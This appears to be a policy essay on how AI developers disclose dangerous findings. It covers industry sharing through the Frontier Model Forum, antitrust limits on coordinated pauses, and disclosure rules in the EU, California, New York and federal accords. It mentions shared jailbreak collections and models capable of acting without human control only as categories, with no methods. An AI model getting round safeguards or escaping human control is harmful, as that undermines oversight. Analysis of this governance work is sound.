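Szilard wanted physicists to withhold fission results to keep a weapon from Hitler. An AI developer that cites safety when it withholds a finding may also be hiding a poor test result, protecting a profitable method or concealing how small its lead is. Its managers may not be sure which motive is strongest.

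Critics repeatedly accused AI companies of self-interest in 2026, mostly over proposals to coordinate and regulate the pace of development. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) described the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. These critics identify a motive, but that does not prove the companies' fears are insincere. Anthropic also says it accepted a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model, to improve security and alignment.

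An outside reviewer can tell the two motives apart better than the developer can. The reviewer would read the whole finding, decide which details are dangerous and set a date to reconsider the decision. METR's evaluators at Anthropic already have part of this role, since they can publicly dispute what the company removes from their reports.

The reviewers need to be independent too. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that much of the AI safety field depends on money from, and personal ties to, people and groups connected to Anthropic. It gives no example of an assessment that these ties distorted. Still, a rival that suspected bias could dismiss a reviewer's reassurance, so taking no money from the companies they assess would help reviewers be believed.

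Governments can also be secretive about their own reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged President Trump in September to publish the framework under which federal agencies review advanced models. Their case is strong because the public could learn who decides, by what standard and with what right of appeal, without learning anything that would help an attacker.

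### Sharing between companies

Rival developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement that March. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), attempts to break into models, and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and acting without human control. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The full agreement is not public, and Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works.

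Sharing jailbreaks is unlikely to speed up a race, since a rival learns little from them about anyone's lead. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is more likely to do so. A company that hears that a competitor's unreleased model can carry out a complicated cyberattack can strengthen its own safeguards, but it also learns how far ahead the competitor is. In the models of AI races, news of a narrow lead can cause both companies to cut precautions. The Forum could reduce that risk by having members describe the threat and the defence without saying whose model had the capability or how well it performed.

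The agreement's published description includes no requirement for companies to share anything with governments or the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary, often informal briefings to government about new capabilities or early test results, and calls for clearer legal protections to encourage them.

### What competition law allows

American companies that want to share more information have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

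Felstead thinks that joint testing and the exchange of incident reports would probably survive such a challenge. An agreed pause in development is riskier because it could count as a limit on output. He applies the law to four versions of *Coordinated Pausing*, the proposal for a joint halt after a dangerous finding:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
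| Each company decides for itself, without any agreement | Low |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable |
| Each company agrees with the same auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent tests would help the companies' case |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered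 to meet any laboratory with concerns. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Antitrust guidance for AI companies might resemble a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission explained that companies could usually exchange technical information about threats. Such guidance would not cover everything rivals need to know to keep to an agreed pace of development. To check a competitor's compliance, a company would want to know about its training runs, spending and release dates, which are the subjects that worry antitrust officials most. Companies therefore have a legal reason to send this information to a regulator or an outside evaluator instead of to each other. If the recipient reported only whether each company was complying, it would also avoid revealing that the leader was only narrowly ahead.

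Guidance from the agencies would not protect companies from private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit that accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress. Even a weak case could discourage companies from talking to each other.

### What authorities and the public receive

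Most current rules give authorities more than they give the public. The arrangements differ widely in how much they require:

| Arrangement | What goes to authorities | What goes to the public |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary to sign) | Safety framework, a report on each of the most advanced models, and serious incidents | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce major risks |
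| California's SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks of using models internally | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Safety framework |
| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Access to models for up to 30 days before release | Nothing required |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing required | Nothing required |

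The EU code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company that signs it sends detailed documents to the European Commission's AI Office, but can leave out of the public summaries commercially sensitive details and anything that would make its safeguards easier to defeat.

California makes large developers publish more. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why. They normally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency services office, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York's law is broadly similar but has a shorter general deadline. Illinois lawmakers have also considered regulating frontier developers, in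 SB 315. Rivals everywhere can read what any one state requires a company to publish.

California's state government receives regular summaries of the catastrophic risks posed by developers' internal models, but developers report publicly only when they release a model. Officials may therefore learn of a dangerous system months before rival companies do. That could help officials respond early without telling a competitor that it has fallen behind, but it doesn't shorten the monitoring lag between the companies.

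The federal government relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models. The June order also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure access to models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had suggested 90 days instead of 30. Operators can use the time to repair their systems, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

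In the White House Accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the auditors report to the directors, and that the Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

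Better controls could make each company safer without giving rivals any news to react to. But the Accord does little to help the companies trust one another. If an auditor finds that a company is cutting corners to get ahead, the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell its competitors, the government or the public. A company could announce a good audit and keep quiet about a bad one. Since every signatory has promised an audit, outsiders would have reason to take that silence as bad news. But without a common audit method, they could not easily compare the published results.

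Congress had not filled these gaps by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Amodei wants developers to assess a new model's risks before they train it or use it internally, not only before release. According to Hot Air's summary, his plan would make serious incidents public and send the most sensitive material only to independent evaluators or regulators. The plan would give authorities much earlier warning than current rules do.

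### When each route fits

Keeping a finding internal makes most sense when nobody outside the developer needs it to stay safe, as with a training method that makes models more capable but no safer. A flaw that other companies' models share is a poor candidate for withholding, because those companies would go on exposing their users to it.

Authorities or evaluators are better recipients when a response requires legal powers, or when someone has to check a promise without revealing who is ahead. They need the skill to judge what they receive and a way to speak publicly if the developer ignores them. Rival safety teams are suitable recipients for information about a shared flaw with a known remedy, but not for a precise account of a developer's lead.

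A public summary is suitable when many people must prepare for a danger but few could recreate it from a short description. Delayed publication is suitable when defenders can fix the problem in a known period, as with many software flaws. The developer should set the publication date in advance and have a statement ready in case rumours start. It should also be ready to publish early if a rival is about to release the same capability.

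Full publication is most useful when many people could use a finding and they are hard to identify. Nobody can list in advance every engineer who might repair a flaw or every researcher who might notice that a safety method doesn't work. If six companies share a faulty method only among themselves, all six may rely on it. Publication also gives the public, which bears much of the risk, a chance to object before a company acts. This is the best argument for publishing by default and requiring a justification for secrecy.

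Another advantage of restraint is that a developer can reverse it later, whereas rivals keep what they learn from a published method. A short delay for outside review is therefore often worthwhile when a laboratory is unsure whether a finding would help attackers or speed up a race. The argument fails if the effects of the delay are also irreversible, for example if a laboratory finds a hidden flaw in a common training method and its rivals are weeks away from using that method in systems they may not be able to control.
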